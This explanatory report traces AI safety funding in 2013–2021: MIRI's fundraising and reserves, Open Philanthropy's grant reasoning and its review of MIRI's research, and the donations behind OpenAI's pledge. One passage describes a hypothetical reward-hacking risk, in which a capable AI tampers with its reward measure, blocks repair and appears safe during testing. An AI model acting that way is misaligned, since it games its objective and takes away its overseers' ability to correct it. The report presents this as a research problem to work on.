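MIRI's basic target of $625,000 would pay for growth in 2018 but probably not in 2019. Its middle target was $850,000. With $1.25 million, MIRI could hire about twice as quickly as it planned, or pay higher salaries.

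MIRI's fundraising targets depended on guesses about hiring and about when donors would give. In 2016 the guess about donors was badly wrong. MIRI replaced its usual summer and winter drives with a single one in the autumn and asked for at least $750,000, but 251 donors gave only $589,248, according to MIRI (2016). In November it could not tell whether its supporters were losing interest or waiting until the end of the year. MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016) warned that its income so far, $1.73 million, would not cover that year's costs. Donors then gave about $430,000 in December without any appeal, more than in either of the two previous Decembers, when MIRI had run fundraisers.

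The scare was mostly about timing. Still, without the $800,000 from Borgeson and Open Philanthropy, MIRI would have ended the year about $200,000 short.

The 2017 drive raised twice its highest target, and two-thirds of the money was cryptocurrency. Smith and the Crowleys had offered to match up to $300,000 in donations, and MIRI reached that limit within two weeks. In its appeal, MIRI told long-standing supporters that 2017 might be a better year than usual to fund other projects, but added that it knew of nothing more valuable than its own work.

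### What the big gifts did to hiring

Large gifts sometimes let MIRI grow sooner. MIRI said McCaleb's 2013 donation let it advance its research programme faster than planned, and two new research fellows joined the following April. In September 2016, MIRI (2016) expected money from Borgeson and Open Philanthropy to help double its research team again, if other donors kept giving at the previous year's rate. A large gift could pay for a year or two of salaries, but MIRI was trying to fill permanent posts and needed to know who would pay for them after that.

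MIRI allowed for expected grants in its 2017 targets but left out large surprise donations, because it thought it unwise to count on "unpredictable windfalls". Windfalls therefore went into the reserves first and affected hiring later.

Money was often not the main limit on MIRI's growth. In 2014 MIRI raised far less than the $1.7 million it had wanted, but it blamed its slow growth mostly on having too few staff to organise recruitment. In 2016 it grew from six researchers to seven and spent much of its time training the people hired in 2015. In 2017 it raised more than in any earlier year and hired at least five research staff, but the researchers working on its machine-learning agenda left for other projects. Its spending was at the bottom of the $2.1–2.5 million range it had forecast.

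MIRI told donors in late 2016 that it was still "fairly funding-constrained", yet it finished the year with net assets equal to about 21 months of spending. The claim makes more sense as a statement about how many people MIRI was willing to risk hiring. A charity that loses half its income can cut back on conferences immediately, but it has to let researchers go if the money does not return.

The windfall eventually led to higher spending. MIRI spent $3.66 million in 2018 and $6.05 million in 2019, well above the budgets it had used to set its targets. Part of this went on salaries, as MIRI had said it would generally pay excellent research applicants whatever they needed to work there. According to the filings, Soares earned $70,000 in 2017, while another employee, Edward Kmett, earned $428,513 in 2019.

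MIRI's income remained just as uneven. Donors gave it $25.8 million in 2021 and $0.6 million in 2024. It spent $6.5 million in 2024 and had $15.2 million left.

### Smaller nonprofits

AI Impacts was not a separate legal entity in these years. Katja Grace ran it within MIRI, using money that donors had set aside for it. MIRI was willing to support research on strategy and forecasting if someone else paid and it needed little management, but it kept its general funds for technical research. MIRI's income for 2015 included $80,480 for AI Impacts. At least some of this probably came from the $49,310 that FLI's competition had awarded the project. AI Impacts published 31 articles and 27 blog posts that year, so each piece cost very little, although the posts varied a lot in length and ambition.

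The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), run by Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, worked on nuclear war and other catastrophes as well as AI. It spent about $117,000 in 2017, roughly a twentieth of MIRI's budget. Unusually for this field, it had received grants from the US Department of Homeland Security, but these ended and its spending fell. It still produced many papers on AI strategy and policy, including a survey of projects that aimed to build artificial general intelligence.

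The Center for Applied Rationality began inside MIRI, and in 2012 their income and expenses were hard to separate. By 2013 the Center had its own accounts, and some donors who had supported MIRI's work on rationality moved to the Center, as both organisations had planned. The Center's clearest contribution to AI safety was a summer programme run with MIRI to train potential researchers. Farquhar's figure of $40,000 for rationality training in 2016 covers only a small part of what the Center spent.

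### The new intermediaries of 2017

Andrew Critch, a researcher MIRI had hired in 2015, founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in 2017 to help university groups and other organisations working on existential risk. BERI also made grants with money from Tallinn, according to Timelines Wiki. MIRI received $200,000 from BERI in 2017, half of it in December.

BERI thus gave Tallinn, one of MIRI's longest-standing donors, another way to support it. An intermediary can improve on direct giving if its staff know the recipients better than the donor does, but Critch had worked at MIRI, so BERI was hardly an independent judge of MIRI's work. BERI passed this role to the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019. In 2021 Tallinn's grants reached $15–20 million a year, largely because the price of ether had risen.

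The Long-Term Future Fund, which also started in 2017, collected donations from members of the public. It was one of the Effective Altruism Funds, which let donors choose a broad cause and leave the individual grants to an expert. Nick Beckstead, who was also a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, chose the fund's grants. This saved small donors a lot of work and gave them a well-informed grantmaker, but those who wanted to support projects Open Philanthropy had overlooked were relying on a member of its staff to choose them.

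The fund made grants irregularly at first, and a reorganisation in 2018 made them more frequent. It later gave increasingly to individuals, whose grants a large foundation might consider too small. This gave the fund a more distinct purpose than in 2017, when its manager could already recommend far more money through his other job.

### How independent donors compared the charities

Donors who wanted to choose for themselves had little information to guide them before December 2016, when someone writing as Larks published a comparison of organisations working on AI risk. The comparison became an annual series on the Effective Altruism Forum. The first edition, *2017 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity*, covers research from 2016 despite the year in its title.

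Larks assessed charities much as a financial analyst assesses companies, by reading each organisation's papers from the past year, judging how much they helped, and comparing the result with the organisation's budget. Larks also considered how likely someone else would have been to write the same paper. A theorem that only people worried about AI risk would bother to prove scored well, while standard machine learning work scored badly because another laboratory might have done it anyway. For papers with several authors, Larks gave most of the credit to the first author's organisation.

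MIRI did well by this standard in 2016. Larks was most impressed by "logical induction", a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. But Larks thought MIRI's move towards machine learning might be a mistake, because other researchers could do that work. Larks also criticised the institute for paying its lead researcher, Yudkowsky, to write for a start-up he partly owned.

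None of the organisations that Larks consulted said it had enough money. Charities rarely tell donors to give elsewhere, so outside comparisons are useful. In the 2017 edition, Larks thought MIRI had not repeated the previous year's success. Larks considered supporting it a "long-shot bet" on its own view of how AI would develop, but thought nobody could replace it if that view was right. GCRI stood out for producing so much with so little money. FHI asked not to be included, so the comparison left out one of the most important alternatives.

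Larks admitted that the final judgement was subjective. Counting papers also favours groups that publish often and largely misses conferences, training and advice. It indicates the average value of past spending, but donors need to know what the next $10,000 would achieve. The method became less suitable for MIRI from early 2017, as the institute kept a growing share of its results private. Donors gave it record sums that December, when they had less public research to judge it by than before, and its full review of the year did not appear until the following November.

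Recommendations from individuals may have mattered as much as the comparisons. MIRI thought that public posts had encouraged some of the gifts it received at the end of 2016, and mentioned advice from Owen Cotton-Barratt of FHI and from Beckstead and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy. All three were well informed, but they worked for organisations with close ties to MIRI. Cotton-Barratt's choice was also weak evidence on whether MIRI was better than FHI because, as Larks pointed out, donating to his own employer would have been inappropriate.

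### What the accounts leave out

American charities report their largest donors to the tax authorities, but most can remove the names from the copies they publish. MIRI's public filings can therefore be used to check how much it received, but not who gave it. Readers have to rely on MIRI for the names, and it respects requests for anonymity. The two large anonymous gifts, in 2015 and 2017, totalled $1.23 million, a tenth of what it raised in the five years. Either could be from someone MIRI names elsewhere in its accounts, in which case the field had even fewer large donors than it seems.

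Donors are harder to identify when they give through donor-advised funds, because the foundation that makes the payment might not tell the recipient who recommended it. Tax filings alone cannot show how much of MIRI's income came through such funds.

Donations prompted by advice are even harder to trace. Raising for Effective Giving passed $93,548 to MIRI in 2016, but MIRI put the group's total support at closer to $150,000 after including gifts made through a partner foundation.

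The price of donated cryptocurrency can change a lot before a charity sells it. In 2017 MIRI's net assets rose by about $730,000 more than its reported surplus, and in 2018 they rose by about $790,000 less. The most likely explanation is that coins MIRI still held gained value and then lost it. Tax filings leave such gains and losses out of income until the charity sells the coins. MIRI's reserves at the end of 2017 were therefore less secure than they looked.

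The totals can also include money for other people's work. In 2015 MIRI's contributions included the funds for AI Impacts and a $36,750 FLI grant it was administering for the researcher Ramana Kumar. But MIRI (2018) excluded AI Impacts' money when it reported raising about $4.3 million by late November 2018. The sums are small compared with MIRI's own budget, but $80,480 was probably most of what AI Impacts had.

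## How Open Philanthropy chose its grants

Open Philanthropy made its first large AI safety grant in August 2015, adding $1,186,000 to FLI's competition. Within two years it was one of the field's largest donors and had published unusually long explanations of its grants, some of which sharply criticised the recipient. Its staff wrote most of these explanations for the public after making the decision, so they are better evidence of the arguments staff were willing to defend than of what actually persuaded them.

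### The 2015 report

Open Philanthropy's overview of AI risk, published the same month, was what it calls a shallow investigation, a brief look at a subject to decide whether it deserves a longer one. Open Philanthropy had started by asking why the arguments about AI risk had made so little impression on mainstream computer scientists. In 2014 its staff interviewed Stuart Russell, Thomas Dietterich and Tom Mitchell, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. They paused this work when they heard about FLI's conference in Puerto Rico, which they attended.

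Open Philanthropy was impressed by the open letter that followed the conference. It was unsure how many signatories worried about losing control of advanced AI, but saw cause for concern either way. If they did worry, that was a reason to take the risk seriously, and if they had signed without thinking about it, then the people best placed to examine the risk were failing to do so. The second point is a fair argument that the subject was neglected, but it has no bearing on whether the risk is real. On this reasoning, an expert could lower Open Philanthropy's concern only by writing a good counterargument, and it had found the published ones unconvincing.

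Open Philanthropy identified promising research partly through two scientific advisers, Dario Amodei, then at the Chinese search company Baidu's laboratory in California, and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford. They wanted AI systems that could learn people's values, recognise when their own predictions were unreliable, make their decisions easier to understand and cope with unfamiliar situations, all of which was close to ordinary machine learning.

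### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

In 2016 Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, wrote the public case, which judged AI risk by the same criteria as any other cause: importance (how many people a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it), and tractability (whether more work could make a difference).

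AI stood out on importance. Open Philanthropy worried about misuse, for instance by an authoritarian government, and about accidents of the kind Bostrom had described. Karnofsky did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, because he expected people to take precautions, but, as in 2015, the argument rested on the size of the possible damage. He gave less weight to unemployment and inequality because he expected those problems to develop gradually, do less extreme harm and attract more attention from others.

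Karnofsky's view on neglectedness had changed little since 2015. He still thought very few machine-learning experts were working to reduce the largest risks. Musk was the only private donor he knew of on a similar scale, and had by then turned his attention to OpenAI. Karnofsky conceded that this could change, since several well-funded laboratories had expressed interest in safety and might end up doing everything that Open Philanthropy planned to pay for.

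Tractability had been his biggest doubt for years. If advanced AI was many decades away, researchers would probably build it with methods not yet invented, and safety work on current methods would be wasted. He changed his mind partly because he came to think advanced AI might arrive within 20 years, and partly because researchers had shown him problems people could start on at once.

One of these involves reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. DeepMind had trained such a program to play Atari games, with the score as its reward. As long as the program can act only inside the game, it has to play well to get a high score. A much more capable program acting in the real world might find it easier to tamper with whatever measures the reward, and then stop anyone from repairing it. It could look safe in testing, because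 it would not discover this strategy until it knew enough about the world. Researchers could try to design learning systems without this flaw long before any system could exploit it.

Karnofsky also argued that even if the particular projects proved useless, they would increase the number of technically trained people thinking about the risks. This is reasonable as field-building, but it means that almost any competent project can count as a success. Daniel Dewey, who now ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI, gave a more positive version of the argument in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). He wrote that nobody can run repeated experiments on the long-term future of civilisation, but a funder can at least measure whether a field is growing. He accepted that growth might be the wrong goal.

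### A 10% chance within 20 years

Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy would probably have worked on AI risk even if advanced AI were sure to be far off. The possibility that advanced AI was near made AI risk a major priority.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed test, which AI could pass in several ways. It might do all the scientific work needed to develop another world-changing technology. It might do the jobs that employed most of the world's full-time workers in 2016, or that earned more than half the world's wages, at about the same cost as people. Or an AI technology such as surveillance might itself cause a change that large. The definition is looser than Bostrom's superintelligence,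 because a system could qualify by being very good at only a few important things.

He thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also find a chance of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would find at least 1%.

Surveys and trends supported the figure but had little influence on it. Karnofsky considered the survey that Open Philanthropy had cited in 2015 the most useful. The leading AI researchers surveyed gave a median date of 2024, and a mean of 2034, for a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs. Karnofsky suspected that most of them had answered without much thought, and that people who take part in such surveys may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. Other forecasters had asked when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human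 brain. Such computers might already have done so, but processing power is a poor guide to what software can do.

The estimate relied mostly on long conversations with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, another machine-learning researcher. With three other early-career researchers, they listed the "core open problems" in AI, meaning kinds of reasoning that people can do but nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. The list did not look especially long, and several of the problems might have overlapping solutions. Deep learning was also making fast progress on very different tasks. For example, the best error rate in a leading image-recognition contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough. The combined views of the people who worked on the list suggested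 a probability of at least 10%.

Outsiders could check very little of this. The list was unpublished, the conversations were private, and Karnofsky wrote that he did not expect to convince anyone who lacked access to them. His three main advisers were close friends, were early in their careers and, as he admitted, did not represent AI researchers in general. He offered some signs that his 10% figure was more than a guess. He would have lowered it if the list had been longer or more varied. He also gave meat grown from stem cells a 5% chance or less of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, so he was not giving 10% to every exciting technology.

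### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy did not expect most of its grants to succeed. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that it was open to work with more than a 90% chance of failing if the possible benefit was large enough. Venture capitalists think similarly about start-ups. In an example from Open Philanthropy, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing.

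The historical evidence for this approach was a few major successes, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's research on crop yields in poor countries and Katharine McCormick's funding of the work that led to the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky acknowledged in a footnote that a list of successes doesn't show how many similar gambles failed. He replied that these donors would probably have been on anyone's short list of philanthropists in their subjects before they succeeded, so he had not picked them from a huge number of candidates.

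Open Philanthropy's staff could recommend a grant without strong evidence or the agreement of most experts, although it would worry them if no expert agreed at all. They were not supposed to avoid a good idea just because it would be hard to justify in writing. Karnofsky wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, because he thought large groups tend to settle on projects that are easy to defend. In 2016 a grant needed approval only from Karnofsky and Cari Tuna. They hoped eventually to leave most choices within a subject to the staff member who knew it best.

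The approach suits research on AI risk, but it makes the funder's judgement very hard to test. A donor whose grants each have a 10% chance of success has about a one in eight chance of seeing 20 in a row fail, in which case it will look for years like a donor who chooses badly. Judging AI grants takes even longer, because nobody will know whether some of the research was useful until much more advanced systems exist.

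### Staff time and money

In 2016, making AI a "major priority" mainly meant committing staff time to it. Karnofsky considered senior staff time scarcer than money, and warned that Open Philanthropy might not make many large grants that year. Dewey would work on AI full-time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead would each give it a substantial part of their time. Karnofsky would normally have preferred a cause with more "shovel-ready" grants, which staff could investigate quickly because a suitable organisation was already at work. But he expected that time spent learning about AI would lead to better grants in later years.

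In *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*, Karnofsky reported over $100 million in grants across all causes for 2016, up from under $20 million in 2015. About $11 million went to AI risk, although it was the top priority for senior staff time. Biosecurity received a bit over $21 million, criminal justice reform about $20 million and farm animal welfare about $15 million.

A shortage of staff also gives a funder a reason to back a few established people with large sums, because a $5 million grant doesn't take 100 times as much work as a $50,000 one. Open Philanthropy's approach to academics made the shortage worse. Dewey described his grants as "relationship-based", because Open Philanthropy's interests were unusual and he had to spend a long time discussing them with professors and students. He gave some professors small planning grants for these discussions before they settled on a project.

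### What it wanted to fund

Open Philanthropy wanted leading machine-learning researchers to direct the technical work. Karnofsky feared that other scientists would take the whole subject less seriously if funders promoted particular lines of research without those researchers' support. Dewey thought universities already had people with the right skills but needed professors who would take on students, students who wanted to work on safety, and workshops where both could meet others with the same interests. Each of these is hard to get without the others, and he thought a donor could help by paying for all three at once. In 2017 he was planning fellowships for doctoral students, whom he considered a likely source of good ideas.

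A major test Dewey used to choose between projects was whether they would be useful if AI that can do roughly anything a person can arrived within about 20 years. Mathematical research that might need 30 years would do badly on this test. Karnofsky had used the same time limit to argue that the subject was urgent, citing an estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within that period. That estimate allows up to a 90% chance that it takes longer, but Dewey argued that Open Philanthropy could make the biggest difference if the time was short. This is plausible, since other funders would have years to join in if it was long.

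Karnofsky was much warier of policy work. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had said it was too early to campaign for regulation, because the risks and the options were still poorly understood. A year later Karnofsky thought that regulating AI would probably be unhelpful and could slow down useful technology or drive research abroad. He also worried that anyone he paid to think about misuse would want to attract attention to it, and might make a hasty law more likely. He was still interested in institutions that could credibly analyse when governments should step in, even if they concluded that governments should do nothing for the foreseeable future.

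Technical research seemed safer from this point of view. Open Philanthropy guessed that if computer scientists were visibly working on the risks, other people would see less need for regulation. Research on AI strategy was also harder to fund. Dewey said in 2017 that "we're not really sure how to build this field", because no academic discipline combined machine learning with geopolitics and the history of technology. He was making a few experimental grants to see who did well. Both the caution and the lack of candidates pushed money towards technical work, and it's hard to say which mattered more.

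### The review of MIRI

MIRI met few of these preferences. It was outside the universities, only one of its researchers had much practical experience of machine learning, and it studied problems in logic that most computer scientists did not connect with AI safety. But it had worked on the subject for longer than almost anyone. Donors wanted to know whether its research was any good, and Open Philanthropy tried to find out.

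Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and received five, all from the agent foundations programme:

| Result | Outside reviews | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| A proof checker that reasons about systems like itself | 1 | Technically impressive |
| Optimal predictors (an unfinished draft) | 2 | Very mixed |
| Inductive coherence | 2 | Competent but unimpressive |
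| Learning when feedback arrives very late | 2 | Competent but unimpressive |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | 0 | No separate verdict published |

The first was about reflective reasoning, or how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. The rest, including logical induction, were about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements.

The four technical advisers were Amodei, Steinhardt, Olah and Paul Christiano. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight outsiders, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. (The outside reviews total only seven, so one reviewer may not have submitted one.) MIRI asked Open Philanthropy to keep logical induction confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed that result, after MIRI presented it to them in person. Dewey spent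 about another 100 hours trying to understand how the programme might make AI safer. Finally, he, Karnofsky, Beckstead and the advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

### Two of the papers

The paper that did best, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, dealt with a problem for a program that installs a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. Each new version must then check its own successor in the same way. The mathematician Kurt Gödel had shown that a consistent, sufficiently powerful logical system can't prove its own consistency, so the program can't prove that its own way of checking proofs is sound. Fallenstein and Kumar solved this by arranging the systems in layers. Each layer assumes that a certain number of extremely large infinite sets exist, and a system that assumes one more of them can trust the proofs of the system below. A program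 that starts by assuming ten such sets can therefore oversee ten rounds of checking.

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. The reviewer called the results an important milestone but noted that the method had not yet been tried on an actual self-updating program.

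Both advisers who read the paper doubted the problem would matter in practice. They expected advanced AI to rely mainly on probabilities and rules of thumb, as people do, and to prove theorems only occasionally. They disagreed about how much this counted against the paper. One found it about as promising as other AI safety research, such as the proposals in FLI's competition, and the other found it less promising than usual.

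The paper on inductive coherence got a cooler reception. Some digits of pi are so far along that no computer could ever reach them. Somebody who cannot calculate such a digit ought to say the probability that it is a 7 is about one in ten, but on a traditional view the probability must be either zero or one, because the digit is fixed. The paper proposed a standard for probabilities of this kind and an algorithm that meets it given unlimited time.

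One professor objected that the algorithm was impossibly slow, and suspected that nobody could tell after a limited time how close its answer was to the final one. An adviser warned that a system could meet the standard and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself after enough further calculation. If it acted on that belief before correcting it, it could do a great deal of harm.

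### What Open Philanthropy concluded

Open Philanthropy likened the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially better. This was a harsh judgment of an institute that spent $1.65 million in 2015, but the five results were not a fair sample of MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, both to learn what extra researchers would add and to avoid papers that Christiano might have worked on with MIRI.

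The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI worked on was crucial to making AI safe. They agreed most firmly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Three of them, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, had also persuaded Karnofsky that transformative AI might come that soon, so his estimate and the verdict on MIRI were not independent. If the three were too optimistic about deep learning, the error would have affected both judgements. Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longest, tended to be the most favourable to MIRI.

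MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more time for discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. The prediction was largely right, but because it applied in either case, its success does not show whether MIRI had made real progress. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) still called the reviews "a very valuable record" of what experts thought. MIRI also used the disagreement to explain to donors, in *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, how its approach differed from other work on AI safety.

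### Why the first grant was $500,000

Open Philanthropy chose to give MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of what MIRI expected to spend in 2016. Removing most of MIRI's need for fundraising would have taken about $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, and would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy thought it could have justified any amount between zero and that. It chose $500,000 partly to show that it valued MIRI without fully endorsing it. It expected to offer similar amounts to academics who were good but not among the very best.

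Open Philanthropy gave MIRI some funding despite the unfavorable reviews of its research, largely because its own judgment of that research might be wrong. Few people were clearly qualified to assess the work, and if it was better than it looked, MIRI would have trouble raising money from conventional sources. MIRI also brought technical people into the field and was unusually pessimistic about standard safety methods. Open Philanthropy thought somebody should be looking for ways those methods could fail.

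Another reason for the 2016 grant was MIRI's early work on the problem of giving AI the right values. MIRI had written about it in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was interested, and the advisers and staff generally agreed that it deserved some support for this. Open Philanthropy also took this record as a sign that MIRI might do something else valuable that nobody could foresee. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

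Besides its doubts about the research, Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject, or reluctant to be associated with it. It told MIRI it had a strong chance of another grant the next year, but that Open Philanthropy would probably stop funding it after two or three years if the case for the research had not become stronger.

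### What changed in 2017

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years. This came to $1.25 million a year, close to the $1.5 million a year it had decided against in 2016. The total was higher than the $3 million it would have given then, because the new grant lasted a year longer.

Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for giving MIRI a larger grant. First, a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Second, it had by then made several other AI grants, so it was less worried that a large one to MIRI would look like a special endorsement. This second reason is unrelated to the quality of MIRI's research, and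 suggests that concern about appearances had helped keep the first grant small.

Open Philanthropy gave one review a lot of weight even though its advisers, on balance, still left it sceptical. Hits-based giving helps explain why. Suppose a piece of research has a 5% chance of being worth $100 million to the field and is otherwise worthless. Its expected value is $5 million, but most reviewers will predict that it comes to nothing, and they will probably be right. A funder that goes by the average review will reject it. One that looks for hits mainly needs to know whether the 5% chance is real, and a single excellent reviewer who sees something in the work is some evidence that it is. The danger is that if enough people review a result, one of them will eventually like it. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer or say how many other people had given an opinion on logical induction.

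MIRI's funding continued to grow. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another $2,652,500 over two years, on top of the 2017 grant, and lists $7,703,750 in 2020. The arguments for and against the 2019 grant were much the same as before, but a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements, although Karnofsky preferred to have few decision-makers.

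### The grants from 2015 to 2018

The table lists each grant under the year it was awarded. The yearly totals come from *A genealogy of AI safety*, and "other grants" is each year's total minus the named grants.

| Year | Grants | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FLI's competition, $1.19 million | $1.19 million |
| 2016 | CHAI at Berkeley, $5.56 million; MIRI, $0.5 million; other grants, about $0.5 million | $6.56 million |
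| 2017 | OpenAI, $30 million; MIRI, $3.75 million; Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, $2.4 million; FHI, $2.0 million; other grants, about $5 million | $43.2 million |
| 2018 | FHI's programmes, up to $17.5 million, for AI and other subjects | No comparable total |

The 2018 row leaves out smaller grants. Counting all of FHI's mixed award, however, would exaggerate spending on AI.

The total for 2016 is about $4.4 million less than the $11 million that Karnofsky reported. The difference is the sum of the Montreal and FHI grants. Karnofsky counted a grant as soon as he and Tuna had approved a recommendation, even if the staff still had to check the recipient and sign an agreement. He therefore included both grants in 2016, although Open Philanthropy did not award them until 2017. Adding his figure for 2016 to the later total for 2017 would count them twice.

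The table reflects Open Philanthropy's stated preferences fairly well. CHAI and the Montreal institute, where Yoshua Bengio led the work, were both groups of established AI academics. CHAI's 2016 grant was 11 times the size of MIRI's, or just over twice as large per year of funding. The jump in 2017 is harder to reconcile with what Open Philanthropy had published. In his plans for that year, Karnofsky guessed that grants in each major cause would be broadly similar to those of 2016, although he could not say whether the total for any one cause would rise or fall. The grant to OpenAI alone was nearly three times the 2016 figure for AI.

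### Friends and the "echo chamber"

Before joining Open Philanthropy, Dewey had worked at FHI and FLI and had been a research associate at MIRI, all three of which are in the table. Christiano had collaborated with MIRI before he helped to judge it. Karnofsky had become friends with other people interested in effective altruism, and shared a house with some of them. In the case for making AI a priority, he wrote that he might be in an "echo chamber", in which his closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced his views.

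He replied that if he refused to take advice from friends, or to consider funding them, he might miss the grants that mattered most. He expected a few of the best grants to account for most of the good that Open Philanthropy did, and he thought the people who shared its values were among the likeliest to spot them. As precautions, he proposed that staff tell decision-makers about their connections, look for the best counterarguments and consult colleagues who had no ties to the applicant. Key staff would also try to understand the most important questions for themselves.

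This explains why a funder might accept the risk, but it doesn't show that the precautions were enough. Hits-based giving makes favouritism harder to detect. Karnofsky expected good grants to look like mistakes to outsiders at first, and he expected most of them to fail, so neither criticism nor failure would be clear evidence that he was favouring his friends.

In early 2016 Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers whom it did not know well to discuss its plans, making a particular effort to include sceptics. It had spoken to 25 of them by the time Karnofsky published his case. Most seemed generally supportive, though few had spent much time on the subject, and the staff met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. Some well-known researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to take part, so the plans were probably less popular than these conversations suggested.

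In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it funded, and edited its post on hits-based giving to reflect the change. Two months later it made a $3.75 million grant to MIRI. The grant page mentions no personal ties, but this is not evidence that there were none, since the new policy was not to disclose them.

### What the published reasons leave out

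The person who had investigated a grant normally recommended it in an internal document. Once the decision-makers had approved the basic case, other staff "translated" the document into a version suitable for publication. Karnofsky set up the process this way so that investigators would not avoid good grants that were hard to explain. As a result, the public version may omit arguments that persuaded Karnofsky and Tuna.

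MIRI's staff also read the page about the 2016 grant before Open Philanthropy published it. They could correct errors, but they could also object to criticism, and readers don't see the earlier drafts. The published page still included plenty of criticism, and it mentioned "instances of unprofessional behavior" by MIRI's staff. It gave no examples, and readers can't tell whether Open Philanthropy ever meant to include any.

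Open Philanthropy said that it chose the size of MIRI's grant partly for the message it would send, and that some of the money was compensation for taking part in the review. These were probably real motives, because they were slightly embarrassing and Open Philanthropy had little to gain by admitting them. The broad arguments about AI risk are less informative about individual grants, because they would support funding almost any group in the field.

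The public record of the review is also incomplete. Open Philanthropy published the outside reviews of the three finished papers and the reviews by three of its four advisers; the fourth did not agree to publication. It did not publish the reviews of the unfinished draft, or Dewey's and Christiano's assessments of logical induction, the result that did most to change its mind a year later.

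## OpenAI, DeepMind and money from companies and founders

Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant of these years, $30 million, went to OpenAI, which worked mostly on making AI more capable. OpenAI was legally a charity but operated much like a company laboratory, and both Farquhar and Open Philanthropy counted it, like Google DeepMind, as part of industry.

Laboratories like these make the period's funding hard to total. For part of 2016 and 2017, Musk gave OpenAI $5 million a quarter. At that rate, four months of his donations would match what the entire AI safety field spent in 2016, by Farquhar's estimate. Yet Farquhar thought OpenAI ended 2016 with the equivalent of at most one and a half people working on safety, who would cost $450,000 a year at his rate of $300,000 each. Counting all of OpenAI's money as AI safety funding would therefore mostly measure ordinary AI research, but including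 only the safety staff would leave out most of what Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for.

Funding for DeepMind and Google Brain is hard to measure for a different reason. Google paid for both, so they had no donors, announced no grants and filed no charity accounts.

### The $1 billion pledge

OpenAI launched in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges. The donors it named were Musk, Altman, Thiel, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, Amazon, the Indian technology company Infosys, and YC Research, a nonprofit linked to Y Combinator.

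Musk suggested that OpenAI announce $1 billion in funding. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them in an email that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", and he offered to cover whatever nobody else provided. OpenAI (2024) published the email after he sued. At the launch, OpenAI warned that it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. But press reports soon treated the pledge as money already given, and Fortune (2018) wrote that the group had formed "with over $1 billion in donations".

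The nonprofit received $133.2 million from its founding to the end of 2021, according to TechStory's summary of its tax filings. That is about 13% of the pledge. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Brockman later testified that the total was under $150 million, as *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reported. The three accounts are consistent, but all of them rely on figures from OpenAI.

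Donors may not have broken their word about the other $867 million, since nobody has published a schedule for paying it and OpenAI switched to raising money from investors in 2019. In 2018, however, OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million and raised just under $50 million, according to The Verge's trial coverage in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. YC Research, one of the nine named donors, never gave anything.

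### Who gave the $133 million

The table sets the largest gifts on record against the total in the tax filings.

| Donor | Amount | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | About $38 million | 2016 to 2020, including office rent |
| Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation | $30 million | Committed in 2017, over three years |
| Gabe Newell | $20 million | 2018 |
| Sam Altman | $3.75 million | A loan that he later forgave |
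| Everyone else | About $41 million | What remains of the total |
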